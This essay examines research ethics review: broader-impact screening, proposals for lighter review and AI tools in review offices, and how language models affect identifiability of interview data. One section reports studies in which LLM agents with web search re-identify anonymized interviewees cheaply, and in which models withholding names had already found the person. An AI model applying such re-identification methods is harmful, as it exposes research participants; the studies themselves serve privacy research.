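An earlier British experiment gives some support to this view. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how grant applicants in nanoscience had to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their work. Very few discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Waeiss and colleagues think review boards are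 also ill-equipped for the task.

The applicants who did look further had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which is roughly what the Stanford panel provides. Many harms are also fairly easy to foresee. The designers of the hospital score could have checked, before anyone used it, whether spending reflected illness equally well in Black and white patients. Misuse by strangers is harder to foresee, and COGR's objection is strongest there. When a Stanford team proposed AI models for analysing remote sensing data, the team argued that authoritarian states already had the means to build such models for surveillance. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption and that naming a danger does not prevent it, but approved the project without asking for a reply.

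### Whether reviewers would block unwelcome research

A panel allowed to consider effects on society might also treat findings it dislikes as harmful. One commenter on Hurley's article recalled a PRIM&R meeting where it became clear that some board staff would consider research supporting gun control harmful. *Environmental health and justice and the right to research* criticises an Alaskan board for refusing to approve a community-based study of chemicals in breast milk. The board had questioned the study's scientific value, which the article describes as paternalism toward the Native communities that wanted answers. The narrow remit in the existing rules did not prevent this overreach, but a wider one would give such a board more grounds for refusal.

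Some of Stanford's applicants had similar worries. One engineer feared that funding would come to depend on a score for scientific merit plus one for social good. Another thought a troubling outcome was a reason to study a subject more. Even so, 11 of the 16 interviewees agreed, to varying degrees, that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal.

Hurley answers that taxpayers fund much research expecting it to serve the public, so they can fairly ask scientists to think about its consequences. Bernstein and colleagues add that a researcher whom the panel turns down can look for money elsewhere. They acknowledge that this defence weakens if more funders adopt the scheme, and they report that at least one panel member wanted to veto several projects. They recommend that the panel publish its principles. These safeguards may be enough for a university institute that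 awards up to $75,000 per seed grant. But NSF supports research across nearly every field, and a scientist it refused on social grounds might have no other source of funding. NSF would need much tighter limits on when reviewers could reject a project.

### The workload

Waeiss and colleagues describe American boards as overburdened and short of resources, and admit that their own method would take a lot of faculty time if it had to cover thousands of proposals. COGR warns that another requirement could discourage scientists from any research that carries risk, or push them toward companies, which face fewer rules.

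Sorting the proposals first would save much of this work. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that the faculty panel would need to read only about half of them if staff screened them. The European Union has done this on a larger scale. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, European Research Council staff generally pre-screened proposals with no immediate ethics issues to see whether outside experts needed to look at them. COGR suggests that NSF ask for a detailed assessment only in higher-risk programmes and let other applicants sign a default statement that they see no significant risk. This would take little work, but it relies on applicants to notice the risks themselves, and most Stanford applicants overlooked at least one.

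### What would show that review changes outcomes

Reviewers can require changes to a study or only to the text that describes it. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Prunkl and colleagues report that the organisers referred 13 papers with ethical concerns to advisers, rejected four, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. An author could revise the impact section without changing the research.

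The published results from Stanford mostly concern what researchers promised and how they felt about it. A stronger test would randomly select some lower-risk proposals for full panel review and require only a statement from the rest. Outside experts could then compare the final designs without knowing which proposals the panel had reviewed. Bernstein and colleagues also suggest checking whether different panel members raise the same concerns about the same proposal. If they do not, a team's safeguards depend partly on who reads its application.

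The most direct evidence would come from reviewing projects after they end. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) recommends this for research ethics generally, because advance approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. In the tutoring project, a reviewer would ask whether the team ran its tests with diverse groups, what the tests showed, and whether the students most likely to drop out learned as much as the others. Bernstein and colleagues planned to request yearly updates on the ethics statements. The final report requested in the 2026 seed grant call covers findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call does not mention the safeguards that researchers promised.

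## The case for lighter review and for AI tools in the review office

Many researchers and university administrators want boards to review less. They complain that approval takes months, that boards disagree about the same study, and that harmless surveys take up time a board could spend on risky trials. Some want the government to exempt more low-risk research from review. Others would keep the reviews but give part of the work to software.

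### Delay and disagreement

In a 2006 paper in *Health Services Research*, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for a single observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took between 52 and 798 days per site, with a median of 286. Their staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per clinic.

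The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites agreed, but 31 sent it to the full board, one declared it exempt, and one rejected it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent form. Only 12% asked for changes to procedure or substance. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

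Those approvals date from the early 2000s, before the Common Rule required review by a single board. HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) set January 2020 as the compliance date for that requirement. A team in Green's position would now usually get one decision instead of 43, though it could still depend on which board made it.

Some disagreement between boards is reasonable because local conditions differ. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, discuss biosafety committees, which review work with engineered genetic material. They note that a safety plan that suits one institution may be wrong for another with different laboratories and less money. The risks of research on people also depend on place. A survey about drug use is riskier in a small town where readers might guess who answered.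 But local conditions can hardly explain why decisions on one low-risk study ranged from exemption to rejection.

Review is also expensive. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2023 report from the organisation that accredits American research protection programmes. The report put a review board's yearly budget at between about $295,000 and $2.5 million, depending on its staff and number of active studies. One leading academic centre told Hosseini and colleagues that its board cost around $4.5 million in 2024. These figures don't measure how much of the money goes on unnecessary work.

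Many social scientists also complain that boards apply rules made for medical experiments to interviews and fieldwork, where the questions change as the researcher learns more. Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, traces this criticism to the 1960s. Grohmann, an anthropologist who heads a research ethics committee in Austria, also reports that applications keep increasing and that members with medical training often feel poorly equipped to judge qualitative studies or new technologies.

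### Whether review prevents harm

Nobody has good evidence of how much harm boards prevent. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of research on American boards. They found evidence of inconsistency and inefficiency, but no published study that had evaluated whether boards were effective. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still urging HHS to convene experts to work out how to measure boards' effectiveness.

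The benefits of review are hard to measure because the harms it prevents can't be counted. Serious injuries are rare in low-risk research, so comparing reviewed and unreviewed studies would require a very large number of both. Researchers may also plan more carefully because they know a board will read the plan, and the board's files would not record that effect.

Because of this gap, defenders of review cannot show that a three-month wait for approval of a survey protected anyone. Reformers also lack evidence that dropping the review would be safe. Exempting more studies could make such evidence even harder to get, because the Common Rule's duty to report unanticipated problems does not extend to exempt research. Harm could increase without boards or the government hearing of it. HHS could reduce this problem by checking a random sample of newly exempt studies after they end.

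### The planned revision of the Common Rule

The federal government has tried to lighten review before. HHS (2011) asked for comments on matching protections to risk and streamlining the review of studies conducted at several sites. The revision that followed in 2017 was meant to reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators".

Universities still wanted more, and their association, COGR, asked HHS to harmonise the rules on human subjects across agencies and remove duplicate requirements. That is a more modest request than releasing studies from review, because universities would still have to review the research, but under one set of rules instead of two.

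The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, took up the same complaints in their 2025 report *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*. Research on people was one of seven areas it covered. The committee worked to a short timetable and offered options rather than recommendations. Its principles were to harmonise requirements, match them to the risk of the research, and use technology to reduce the work. These principles support both wider exemptions and software in the review office, but they do not establish which studies could safely go without review.

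HHS is now planning another revision. The federal regulatory agenda lists it as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight" (RIN 0937-AA16). The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, placed it at the proposed-rule stage in July 2026.

According to Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science news site Hayadan, HHS mainly wants to widen the exemptions for some low-risk studies, clarify what counts as "undue influence" on a person's decision whether to take part, and allow more flexibility over negligible changes to a study's protocol, the detailed plan the board approved. It also wants rules that better suit hospitals where research and quality improvement are part of everyday care.

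*Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reports that HHS says it wants to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". The department argues that the present framework no longer fits modern research and, unless changed, can hold back both scientific breakthroughs and participants' safety. Blizovsky reports that HHS also acknowledges the risks that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the new provisions differently. The second risk is awkward for the reformers because inconsistency is one of their main complaints about the current system.

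Gill, a critic of the Trump administration, believes the plan would weaken protection for vulnerable people so that private industry can make money. Her concern about protection is reasonable, because undue influence includes improper offers and pressure from a relationship, as when doctors recruit their own patients, and a looser definition could make such recruitment easier. Her claim about industry is weaker, because the Common Rule does not bind most company research. Blizovsky adds that HHS protects children, prisoners and pregnant women separately in other parts of its regulations, and that the announced change to subpart A does not show that those protections will disappear.

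Much of this argument is about new exemptions whose full wording HHS had not published when Blizovsky wrote in early October 2026, so nobody could tell which studies would qualify. The journal *Science* had reported fears about weaker protections on September 29. In a separate project, FDA proposed in September 2022 to align its own rules with the Common Rule, and it plans to finish in July 2027.

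Boards can already use expedited review for many minimal-risk studies and for minor changes to approved ones, so Blizovsky asks what these procedures lack. He wants the proposal to specify who would decide whether a study is exempt, how HHS would define low risk, which protections would remain, and how anyone could check or challenge a decision.

For studies that use AI, much depends on what counts as a negligible change. Suppose a team has approval to test a chatbot that coaches people through insomnia, and then switches it to a newer language model. The switch may change only one line of the protocol, but the new model could give different advice to someone who mentions suicidal thoughts. If changes were judged by how much of the protocol they altered, this one would count as negligible despite that risk.

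Austria partly shows what happens when research has no legal duty of review. Grohmann writes that Austrian law strictly regulates ethical oversight in biomedicine but has no equivalent for social science. Researchers there can avoid some bureaucracy, but journals and funders often demand proof of ethics approval anyway. Those who want a review may have no committee to apply to, which can shut them out of international projects and leading journals. Grohmann's institution now accepts applications from outsiders for this reason. American exemptions might not have the same effect, because universities already have boards, but researchers might still need a letter confirming that their study is exempt.

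### What software could do

In 2015, before language models were in wide use, HHS and other US agencies proposed an online tool that would ask researchers a series of questions and decide from their answers whether a study was exempt. They left the tool out of the final rule in 2017. A language model could go further because it can read the application itself instead of relying on a researcher's answers to fixed questions.

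The existing rules limit what such a model could decide. If a study is not exempt, software can advise the board members who review it but cannot replace them. But the Common Rule does not say who must decide whether a study is exempt, and federal guidance only recommends that investigators not decide this themselves. Software could therefore replace human judgment most easily in deciding exemptions, and wider exemptions would increase the number of studies it could exempt.

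In 2024, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues made one of the most developed proposals for using language models in review. As Hosseini and colleagues explain the proposal, a board would start with a general model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on research ethics documents, local policies and the board's own past decisions. The system would also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a collection of documents before answering and giving the model the most relevant passages. A board could then update a policy by replacing a document in the collection, without retraining the model.

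An application could pass through several such tools before a board member read it, and researchers would use the first to write the application. In a program called IRB Draft Generator, they enter a short description of the research, the hypothesis, the criteria for including or excluding participants, and the type of study, and the program reportedly searches the medical literature and produces a draft protocol. Other tools can draft consent forms.

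Grohmann's prototype, EthicAlly, comments on proposals that researchers have already written. The user selects a field and a country and pastes in the proposal. The program sends the text, with detailed instructions, to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4. After 30 to 60 seconds the user receives a report that covers principles every study must meet, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and others that apply only to some studies, such as cultural sensitivity. The report also gives an ethical risk score from 1 to 5 and suggests improvements. EthicAlly doesn't accept clinical research, and Grohmann doesn't want it to make decisions for a committee. Grohmann hopes that better applications will need fewer rounds of revision.

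The review office would use the next tool to check whether an application is complete. This is the simplest task because staff can verify the result quickly. If a model flags a missing contact name on a consent form, someone can look at the form. But the tool would handle only part of the workload, and not the technical judgments that troubled the Tanzanian committees.

The model could then compare the application with earlier ones. A board that let one team keep interview recordings for five years might want to know this before telling another team to delete similar recordings after one year. A reviewer can read the older files and decide whether the two studies are alike. Hosseini and colleagues support this kind of comparison for biosafety committees.

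Finally, the model could suggest ethical concerns and draft a preliminary review. It might catch concerns that a tired or inexperienced reviewer would miss. This output is also the hardest to check, because a reader can judge whether the listed concerns are sensible but cannot see which ones the model left out.

### How the tools have performed

The published tests give little reason to trust the tools researchers can easily find. Hosseini and colleagues describe a preliminary report by Kwon and colleagues, who examined 42 applications built on ChatGPT to help people prepare submissions. Only four were trained specifically for review board work, one of them on a single approved consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe what a board does, the kinds of research it reviews, and the standard requirements for consent. A researcher who picked one of these tools because of its name could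 easily get worse help than the university's own web page offers.

More carefully built drafting tools may do better. Grohmann credits a clinical system by Godwin and colleagues with measurable benefits for people planning submissions. Hosseini and colleagues are more cautious, and point out that nobody has independently validated the developers' claims for IRB Draft Generator.

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan tested whether general chatbots could act as reviewers by giving ten case scenarios to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard. The chatbots identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups, and suggested improvements and corrective actions. But none consistently addressed the rules on how many members must be present for a decision. Their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and their suggestions for monitoring research sites were poor.

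According to Hosseini and colleagues, the experiment did not evaluate the quality of the chatbots' assessments. It shows that the chatbots could raise relevant concerns, but not how often a competent board member would have agreed with them. The models are also several generations old, and current ones are far more capable, so the failures are weak evidence about the tools a board could buy today. The successes are weak evidence too, because a board needs to know how a particular tool performs on the board's own applications. As of January 2026, Hosseini and colleagues knew of no published report on the validity or reliability of the custom chatbots for reviewing applications.

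Testers could plant known problems in realistic applications, such as a missing risk or a dose that differs between the protocol and the consent form, and compare how many of them board members find with and without the AI tool. This would be a better test than measuring the tool's agreement with past decisions. Most of Green's sites, for instance, chose the slower full board review, so a model that copied the majority would score well on agreement but reproduce the delay.

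They would also need to count what the tool misses. Suppose a board receives 1,000 applications a year, of which 50 contain a serious problem. A tool that flags 90% of those 50 and 20% of the rest would flag 235 in all and miss five with serious problems. Members could still find those five if they read all 1,000 applications, starting with the flagged ones, but nobody would review them if the board used the tool to declare the other 765 exempt.

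### Objections and safeguards

Applications often contain information that researchers never publish. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a protocol that names the tribal community where a study will take place, though the eventual article omits the name to protect participants. If someone pastes the protocol into a commercial chatbot, the company may keep the text or use it to train later models. EthicAlly makes users confirm that they have removed identifying information about participants, which helps only if they recognise what is identifying. It also tells them that neither the app nor Anthropic keeps the proposal after generating the report.

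A board could instead run a model on its own institution's computers, as Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan suggest. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the equipment, expertise and maintenance could cancel out the savings. A contract that forbids an outside company from keeping or reusing the text would be cheaper, but the board would have to trust the company to honour it.

Training a model on a board's past decisions could also reproduce the board's biases. Grohmann notes that some social scientists suspect medical committees of bias against qualitative research. If they are right about a particular committee, a model trained on its files would repeat the bias and make it look like established practice. Someone would have to examine the old decisions before using them for training, which would add back some of the work the tool is meant to save. Bias is easier to deal with in retrieval than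 in fine-tuning, because a reviewer can see which earlier case the model relied on and reject the comparison.

Models may also invent references, or summarise a drug's safety record from abstracts and miss a risk that appears only in the full paper. Hosseini and colleagues worry that such an error could pass from the researcher's application into the board's decision. A model reviewing another model's text might have no better information with which to catch the error. As Grohmann acknowledges, human reviewers also make errors and vary in their judgments, so models should be compared with an ordinary board rather than a perfect one.

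Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves recognised that members might defer to the tool. In a passage that Grohmann quotes, they warned that members "may feel less inclined to engage deeply" if they think an AI system has already done the hard part. Boards could ask members to write down their own concerns before they see the model's list. That would keep members' judgment independent but save less time. Overworked boards will be most tempted to skip this step because they have the strongest reason to want shorter meetings.

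It may also be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a model overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, the assigned member relies on its summary, and the board approves the trial. The member, the university and the software company could blame one another. Grohmann adds that a model's explanation of its answer does not always match how it reached that answer, so an investigator may not be able to reconstruct the mistake from the record.

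Porsdam Mann and colleagues think regular audits and human oversight can make these risks acceptable. Hosseini and colleagues accept a supporting role for AI but want a person to always make the final decision, because ethical review involves value judgments. Some of them work for Advarra, a company that sells review services, or for the body that accredits research protection programmes, so they have a professional interest in how boards work. Their position matches current law for studies that are not exempt. But requiring a human decision would mean little in practice if the person making it had read only the model's summary.

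## When analysing people's words with a language model counts as research on them

Lighter review depends on an easy way to tell harmless studies from risky ones. For studies of existing text, that has mostly meant checking whether names have been removed. Language models make this check less reliable because they can sometimes identify a speaker from what the person says.

Suppose a university team interviews forty hospital nurses about short staffing. A language model transcribes the recordings and labels each passage with a theme, such as "fatigue" or "conflict with managers", a step called coding. The nurses talk about mistakes they have made, colleagues they distrust and patients they remember. The team deletes every name before the analysis.

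### Who did the interviewing

The Common Rule still covers this study after the names are deleted. The nurses are human subjects because the team got its information by talking to them. In guidance from 2018, HHS confirms that this holds even if investigators remove all direct and indirect identifiers before analysing anything, because the people who removed them may still know who said what.

The study could still be exempt. But a nurse who admits to a medication error could lose her job if the transcript leaked, so the team needs at least a limited review unless its records no longer readily identify anyone.

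If another researcher later gets the transcripts from an archive, however, HHS does not count their work as research on human subjects as long as they cannot readily find out who the nurses are. For instance, an agreement might forbid the archive to release the key that links transcripts to names. Federal officials gave a similar answer about third parties in a letter on the website of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2017), assuming that the data would not be identifiable to the third party.

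Two researchers can therefore run the same model on the same forty files, and only one of them has to go to a review board. This difference was easier to defend when the archive user would have needed weeks of searching to identify a nurse. If an investigator unexpectedly learns who someone is, HHS considers the project research on human subjects from then on, and it needs review unless it is exempt. A model with web search makes this more likely, since it may come across a nurse's name while checking a detail of her story.

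### How a model identifies someone without a name

A nurse might mention that she works nights in a children's burns unit, retrained after ten years in the army, and once spoke to a local newspaper about staffing. Each detail fits many people, but together they may fit only her. A model can extract these details, turn them into search queries, read the results and compare the candidates. It can also infer traits that a speaker never states, such as income or place of birth. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, so the models mainly lower the cost of the work.

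Much of the evidence comes from 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to pick out the 24 interviews that discussed published work from the 125 with scientists. A second model, with web search, matched six of them to particular publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the speaker. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and reported nine correct identifications and two wrong ones. Neither Li nor Lermen's group had a list of the true identities, so they judged the matches by hand.

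Lermen and colleagues could check their answers in another test. They found 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked a model to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. But people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't hiding, so they are probably easier to find than most.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went back to the Anthropic interviews in October 2026 and searched all 1,250. They counted a match only if repeated runs produced the same person, and found 43 matches (3.4%). To create a test with known answers, they generated 822 artificial interviews from the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three publicly downloadable models identified 15% to 28% without web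 search, using only what they had learned in training.

The 3.4% figure is the better guide to ordinary interviews, though still a rough one. If each of the forty nurses had a 3.4% chance of being identified, the chance that at least one could be identified would be about three in four. The real figure for strangers searching the web may well be lower, because most nurses leave less of a public record than a professor. Matches were more common among scientists, who publish, than among other workers. In the artificial interviews, the models on average identified about half of the professors with high confidence but only 6% of the actors. However, a ward manager who read the transcripts would need far fewer clues than a stranger, and none of these experiments tested someone with inside knowledge.

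Standard software for removing names helps only partly. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested 53 of the Anthropic interviews that a model had already linked to a person or small group. After a widely used tool had masked the names, places and dates it could detect, attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers. The researchers' own method, which rewrites identifying combinations of details, cut that to between zero and seven and kept roughly three-quarters of the information they tested for. The rewriting can still remove details that a particular study needs. "A children's burns unit" might become "a specialist ward", for example, which would make the interview useless for research on burns care, though not for research on staffing.

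Telling the model not to identify anyone is less reliable than it looks. When Wen and Li added this instruction for 143 of their artificial interviews, average accuracy at identifying people fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, its searches had already found the right person. A board would do better to ask the team to switch off web search, which isn't needed for coding transcripts by theme.

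### Where the model runs

The choice of software affects who else can access the nurses' words, and therefore what a board is likely to require, but for the team that interviewed them it does not change whether the nurses are human subjects.

A consumer chatbot is the hardest option to approve. The transcripts go to a company's servers under terms written for the general public, which the company can change. Many such services may use conversations to train later models unless the user opts out. If a nurse withdraws, the team can delete its own copy and the chat, but it cannot remove her words from a model already trained on them. The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse suggests warning participants that others may use their answers "in ways we cannot predict". A board could reasonably refuse to let full transcripts go to such a service, even with names removed. At the least, it would want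 identifying details rewritten and the nurses' explicit agreement.

Some data archives have banned uploading their data to public chatbots. *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data*, an April 2026 notice from the large social science archive ICPSR, sets out the conditions for several long-running American health surveys. One of them, NSHAP, a study of older people, treats such uploads as redistribution. The ban includes the version of the data that anyone can download.

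If the university has a contract for the service, the transcripts still sit on a company's servers, but the contract can forbid the company to train on them and limit how long it keeps them. The board needs to see those terms rather than rely on the university's logo on the login page. It should ask how long the company keeps logs, whether its staff can read them, and whether the contract also covers the transcription feature. NC State University reviews the security of even familiar tools once they add AI features, however harmless the data. If a nurse withdraws before publication, the team can delete her transcript and code the rest again, and the company should delete its copy when the contract requires it. A board could probably approve this version after a limited review. NSHAP is more cautious and considers requests to use such services case by case, and only for its public data.

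A study is simplest to approve when the model runs on the researcher's own computer, with no outside company involved. The team stores the data securely in the familiar way, by encrypting the laptop and controlling the backups. Nobody trains a model on the transcripts unless the team does. If a nurse withdraws, the team can delete her file and repeat the analysis, as in a study without AI. NSHAP will consider allowing even its restricted data to be used with models cut off from the internet. However, the team may have to accept a weaker model and check its coding of the transcripts more carefully.

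That advantage disappears if the team fine-tunes the model on the interviews. The model may then memorise passages and repeat them to later users. To remove one nurse's words reliably, the team would have to go back to the original model and fine-tune it again on the interviews with the other thirty-nine.

### The University of Washington's wider definition

The archive user, who never met the nurses, would normally not need board review for any of these versions. But in August 2025 the University of Washington's Human Subjects Division, which runs the university's boards, announced that its interpretation of "human subject" excluded some research that a board should review. The division's newsletter, *For the Record* (2025), gives September 2 as the start date for a broader interpretation.

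The new test is in the University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025). The university now treats de-identified data as identifiable if all of these conditions hold:

- An investigator from the School of Medicine leads the research.
- The research involves AI.
- It uses data from UW Medicine, the university's health system.
- The data would be sensitive if someone re-identified them, as with health information, personnel records or accounts of illegal behaviour.

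An exception applies if the data stay inside a secure UW Medicine environment or if a certified "honest broker" finds that the risk of re-identification is low. The university's Institute of Translational Health Sciences (ITHS) describes an honest broker as a neutral intermediary between the health system and the research team.

Suppose the forty interviews came from a UW Medicine staff survey, and a medical school researcher wants to reuse them without names. The transcripts could count as UW Medicine data, which include much more than clinical records, and the nurses' accounts of their errors might well count as sensitive. If the researcher pastes them into a consumer chatbot, the project needs review. If the researcher uses a university-contracted service, the project avoids review only if the service counts as part of the secure environment or the broker clears the data. Using a model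 on the researcher's own laptop may also require review, even though no company sees the text, because the data have left UW Medicine's systems.

The policy is narrow in other ways. A sociologist elsewhere in the university could do the same project without review. The University of Washington's accompanying guidance also covers medical school studies that set out to enrol the health system's patients, but those patients were already human subjects. According to its *WORKSHEET Engagement* (2025), the university disregards the new clause when deciding whether a study across several institutions must use a single board, which suggests that it sees the clause as a local safeguard rather than a new reading of federal law.

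Researchers can also apply the test themselves, although HHS advises against it, and a researcher in a hurry has an incentive to conclude that the data aren't sensitive.

Review would not necessarily require the nurses' consent. The university expects most early-stage AI studies to go through expedited review, and studies that only reuse data may qualify for a waiver of consent. Participants benefit because a board reads the plan for protecting their data and can require changes. This may be worth having, but the exception for secure storage probably protects people more, because it gives researchers a reason to keep sensitive transcripts away from outside services.

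Supporters of the federal reading can fairly reply that a researcher coding for themes has no interest in finding anyone, and that a contract forbidding re-identification is less burdensome than board review. Their argument is weaker when it relies on the word "readily", because a search that takes four minutes and costs fifty cents is easy by any ordinary meaning, at least for the people it succeeds in identifying. Nobody has settled how boards should apply the word now. A working group hosted by PRIM&R is drafting a worksheet to help boards decide when AI research on existing data involves human subjects under the HHS definition.

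### NIH's controls on data and models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, instead controls where sensitive data can go, whether or not the project counts as research on human subjects. Its rules on generative AI began with controlled-access genomic data, which researchers can get only by applying and accepting conditions. In March 2025, NIH told these researchers in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) that putting such data into a public AI tool breaks those conditions.

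NIH also treats a generative model trained on the data as a derivative of the data. Approved researchers may build one, but they may share it only with approved collaborators and may not keep it after the project closes. In a later request for comments, NIH called these limits a temporary pause and explained that such models may memorise and leak their training data. By the same reasoning, a model fine-tuned on the forty interviews would need as much protection as the transcripts.

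In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy for all research it supports that generates human data. The draft lists types of data that institutions must keep under controlled access, including genomic data, personal health data, precise locations and images of the face. Interview transcripts are not on the list. Voice prints are, but only once they are enrolled in a biometric system, so the policy probably wouldn't require controlled access for ordinary recordings.

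Institutions would still have to assess unlisted data. They could decide to apply controls if the data reveal stigmatising traits or illegal behaviour, or if they cannot reduce the risk of re-identification enough. Both grounds could apply to the nurses' data. Sharing the listed types openly would normally require both explicit consent and a finding by the institution that the risk is very low.

Li asked Anthropic to take down its interview dataset and seek consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that their answers would not be personally attributed to them. People may agree to publication without realising that someone could identify them. NIH's draft would not have governed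 this release, but its double requirement addresses this weakness in relying on consent alone.

The comment period closed on March 18, 2026, and NIH collected the responses in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) supported modernising the rules but objected to fixed categories of data. It wanted controls that match the risk, and security standards that poorer institutions could afford. Matching controls to risk makes sense for transcripts, because some identify nobody while others identify the speaker within a paragraph. Putting them all on the list or leaving them all off would therefore be wrong for many of them.

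### Simulated participants

Researchers can also use an interview to build a simulated participant. The nurse team could give a model one nurse's transcript and ask it to answer new questions as she would, for example about a strike ballot or a proposed shift pattern. The team could then try out a hundred survey questions without contacting her again.

If the team can link the simulation to the nurse, the new answers are arguably identifiable information about her, and the Common Rule covers generating such information as well as collecting it. She agreed to an interview about staffing. If the consent form said that researchers might reuse her de-identified answers, it may technically cover the simulation, but few people who read that would expect a model to vote in their place. A board could ask the team to get specific permission, which is easy while the team still has the nurses' contact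 details. A researcher who gets the interviews from an archive doesn't have those details and, under the federal reading, may not need permission.

The nurse cannot consent for the other people in her story. The University of Washington's worksheet counts someone as a human subject if a researcher obtains identifiable private information about them by talking to another person. A model simulating the nurse might repeat an accusation against a real manager or invent a new one.

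Wen and Li built artificial interviews with real people from public web pages, and their board approved the project as exempt. Yet the best models traced nearly half of the interviews back to the people they were based on, which shows that simulated speech can still expose a real person. Human judges did no better than chance at telling the artificial interviews from real ones, so a leaked simulation could lead readers to credit a nurse with opinions she never expressed. Wen and Li decided not to release their transcripts, and they warn against treating the answers as evidence of what those people think.

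Withdrawal again depends on how the team built the simulation. If the model reads a participant's transcript each time it answers, deleting the transcript ends the simulation. If the team trained one model on all forty interviews to simulate a typical nurse, it can't easily remove one participant's contribution, and it is hard to say which participants the typical nurse represents.

### What would settle the dispute

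Much of this disagreement is about how often someone can identify the speaker in an ordinary research transcript, which nobody has measured. The existing tests used scientists describing their own publications, forum users who had linked to their real names, and people with public web pages, whereas boards more often review studies of nurses, patients, students and teachers.

Researchers could ask participants in past interview studies for permission to try to identify them. The original investigators would prepare the volunteers' transcripts as usual, and models with web search would then try to name the speakers. Because the investigators know who the speakers are, they could count both correct names and wrong ones, which can harm people who were never in the study. A second round should give the models details a colleague would know, such as the hospital and the year. The researchers would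 need to repeat the test as models improve.

The result could change the practical answer a good deal. If one transcript in a thousand were identifiable, a forty-interview study would have about a 4% chance of exposing anyone, rather than about 75%, and the federal reading would look sensible for most work. HHS would still have to decide what rate makes an identity "readily" ascertainable, which it could do in the re-examination of identifiability that the Common Rule already requires.

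Showing that board review is the right remedy would take more evidence than a measured rate. The University of Washington could supply some of it by publishing how many projects its wider definition has brought in, what its boards changed, and how many researchers avoided review by keeping the data inside the secure environment. If most did this, other universities might get the same protection from a rule on where data is kept, without sending more studies to their boards.

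## Studies in which participants talk with an AI, knowingly or not

In the example of the forty nurses, a person asked the questions and a model only read the answers. Other researchers have the model talk with participants, as an interviewer, a counsellor or an opponent in a debate. A board then has to know who is responsible for what the chatbot says, and decide whether researchers may leave participants unaware that it is a chatbot.

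The investigator is formally responsible for what an AI says to participants, because an investigator's duties under the Common Rule make no exception for words produced by software. The company that supplies the model has usually made no commitments to the board. If a chatbot tells a depressed participant to stop taking a prescribed drug, the board will expect the investigator to answer for it, even though the investigator may never have seen the message.

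### Approving a conversation that nobody has written

A board can read an entire interview script and remove cruel or pointless questions, but it can't review in advance the questions an AI improvises. Human interviewers improvise too, but they can rely on their training and see when someone has started to cry.

Researchers who use a chatbot in a study write very little of the conversation themselves. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, discuss the transcripts of DebunkBot, a chatbot that another team built to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Its prompt, the standing instructions for the model, was about 120 words long, and the chatbot produced 1,401,466 words from it. It often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method based on open questions and reflective listening,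 although the prompt never mentioned them. Some participants got angry, and one told the chatbot to "take a hike". A review board could have predicted the topic of these conversations from the prompt, but not much else.

The journal *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the DebunkBot study because of inconsistencies in its data and screening. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. These inconsistencies don't affect the comparison between the prompt and the transcripts.

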